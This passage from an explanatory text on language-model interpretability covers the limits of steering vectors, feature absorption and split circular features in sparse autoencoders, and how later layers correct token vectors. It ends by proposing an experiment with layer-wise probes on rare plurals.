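Steering adds the same vector to every word, but words start at different distances from the boundary. Suppose that plurals score above 0 and that the steering vector raises every score by 2. A noun that starts at −1 moves to 1 and crosses the boundary, but a noun that starts at −5 only reaches −3. Tripling the vector moves both across, but it also raises the first noun to 5, which may be higher than any real plural scores.

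Some attributes can't be steered by adding a single vector. On the circle of months, the twelve steps from each month to the next cancel out, so averaging them to estimate a steering vector for "the following month" gives a vector of length zero. A rotation by 30 degrees works for every month, but it requires multiplying by a matrix rather than adding a vector.

Using a probe's weights as the steering vector causes a different problem, because it can change other attributes too. In the earlier example based on Garg and colleagues, plural adds (1, 0) to a word, animal adds (1, 1), and the best readout for plural is (1, −1). That readout equals two plural vectors minus one animal vector, so adding it to *dog* would apply the plural change twice and remove the animal attribute.

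Results also depend on how researchers measure success. When Li and Subramani added the difference between the average vectors of two grammatical forms, their linear classifier usually changed its prediction. But if the classifier scores the target form's average higher than the other average, adding this difference always moves a word towards the target form, and a large enough multiple will flip almost any word. Changing the model's output is a harder test. Marinov and colleagues found that their added vectors shifted the relative probabilities of words for many concepts but had limited effect on the models' generated text.

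### Exceptions that sparse dictionaries hide

A sparse autoencoder can miss a member of a category even when the model represents it well. Suppose *dogs* contains a plural vector p, and *children* is p + c, where c is specific to that word and at right angles to p. With separate entries for p and c, the autoencoder needs two active entries to describe *children*. If it replaces the entry for c with one for p + c, it needs only one, and its training rewards fewer active entries. The plural entry then has to stay off for *children*.

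The plural entry can exclude *children* with a flat boundary. If p and c have length 1 and the entry scores words along p − c, then p contributes 1 to the score of *dogs*, while *children* scores 1 − 1 = 0. A researcher who looked only at the plural entry would conclude that the model doesn't treat *children* as plural, although a linear probe along p would show that it does. Chanin and colleagues named this effect feature absorption in 2024 and studied it with the first letters of words, where an entry for one letter can fail on some words that begin with that letter.

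Dictionaries also split circles into separate entries. Two entries could describe every point in a plane, but both would usually have to be active at once. Engels and colleagues argue that the penalty on active entries instead favours many entries that each cover a small part of the circle. Individually, these entries can resemble separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on, and researchers see their order around the week only after grouping them.

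### How far later layers repair a token's vector

Later layers can supply information that no input vector contains. The token *sheep* has the same input vector in "the sheep is" and "the sheep are", so a probe on the input vectors cannot distinguish the singular from the plural. A left-to-right model can represent the grammatical number at *sheep* only if earlier words reveal it, as in "these sheep". When a word is split into several tokens, the layers also combine information from them. For such words, Li and Subramani used the vector at the last token, where the layers of most models have access to the earlier ones.

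Later layers also seem to correct small displacements. Gupta and colleagues moved the weekday vectors around the circle at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how much later layers changed. Moves near a weekday had little effect, while moves of the same size between two days had a large one, and the difference grew with each layer. A slightly misplaced *Monday* should therefore have nearly the same effect as a well-placed one. If it lay more than halfway to *Tuesday*, the same process would presumably push it closer to *Tuesday*. The weekdays are common words, though, and a barely trained token may have no such stable region around it.

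Other results suggest that later layers often fail to correct a poor initial vector. Engels and colleagues could redirect a model's answer by changing only the early vector of the starting day, so the later layers evidently used whatever day that vector encoded. Those prompts named the day only once, though, whereas ordinary text often gives several clues. The token *SolidGoldMagikarp* caused bizarre behaviour even though it passed through every layer of its model. In Kim's comparison of two Pythia models, the larger was much better at predicting common words but hardly better at predicting rare ones. Merullo and colleagues likewise found weaker linear structure for facts that seldom appear together in the training text.

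None of these experiments began with a token whose input vector was on the wrong side of a boundary. Researchers could take rare plurals that a probe misclassifies in the input table and follow them through the model by training a new probe at each layer. Half the sentences would show the number before the noun with a word like "these", and half would use "the", which doesn't show it. If the errors disappeared only after "these", the later layers would be getting number from the context. If they also disappeared after "the", the information must have been in the token's input vector in a form that the first probe missed.
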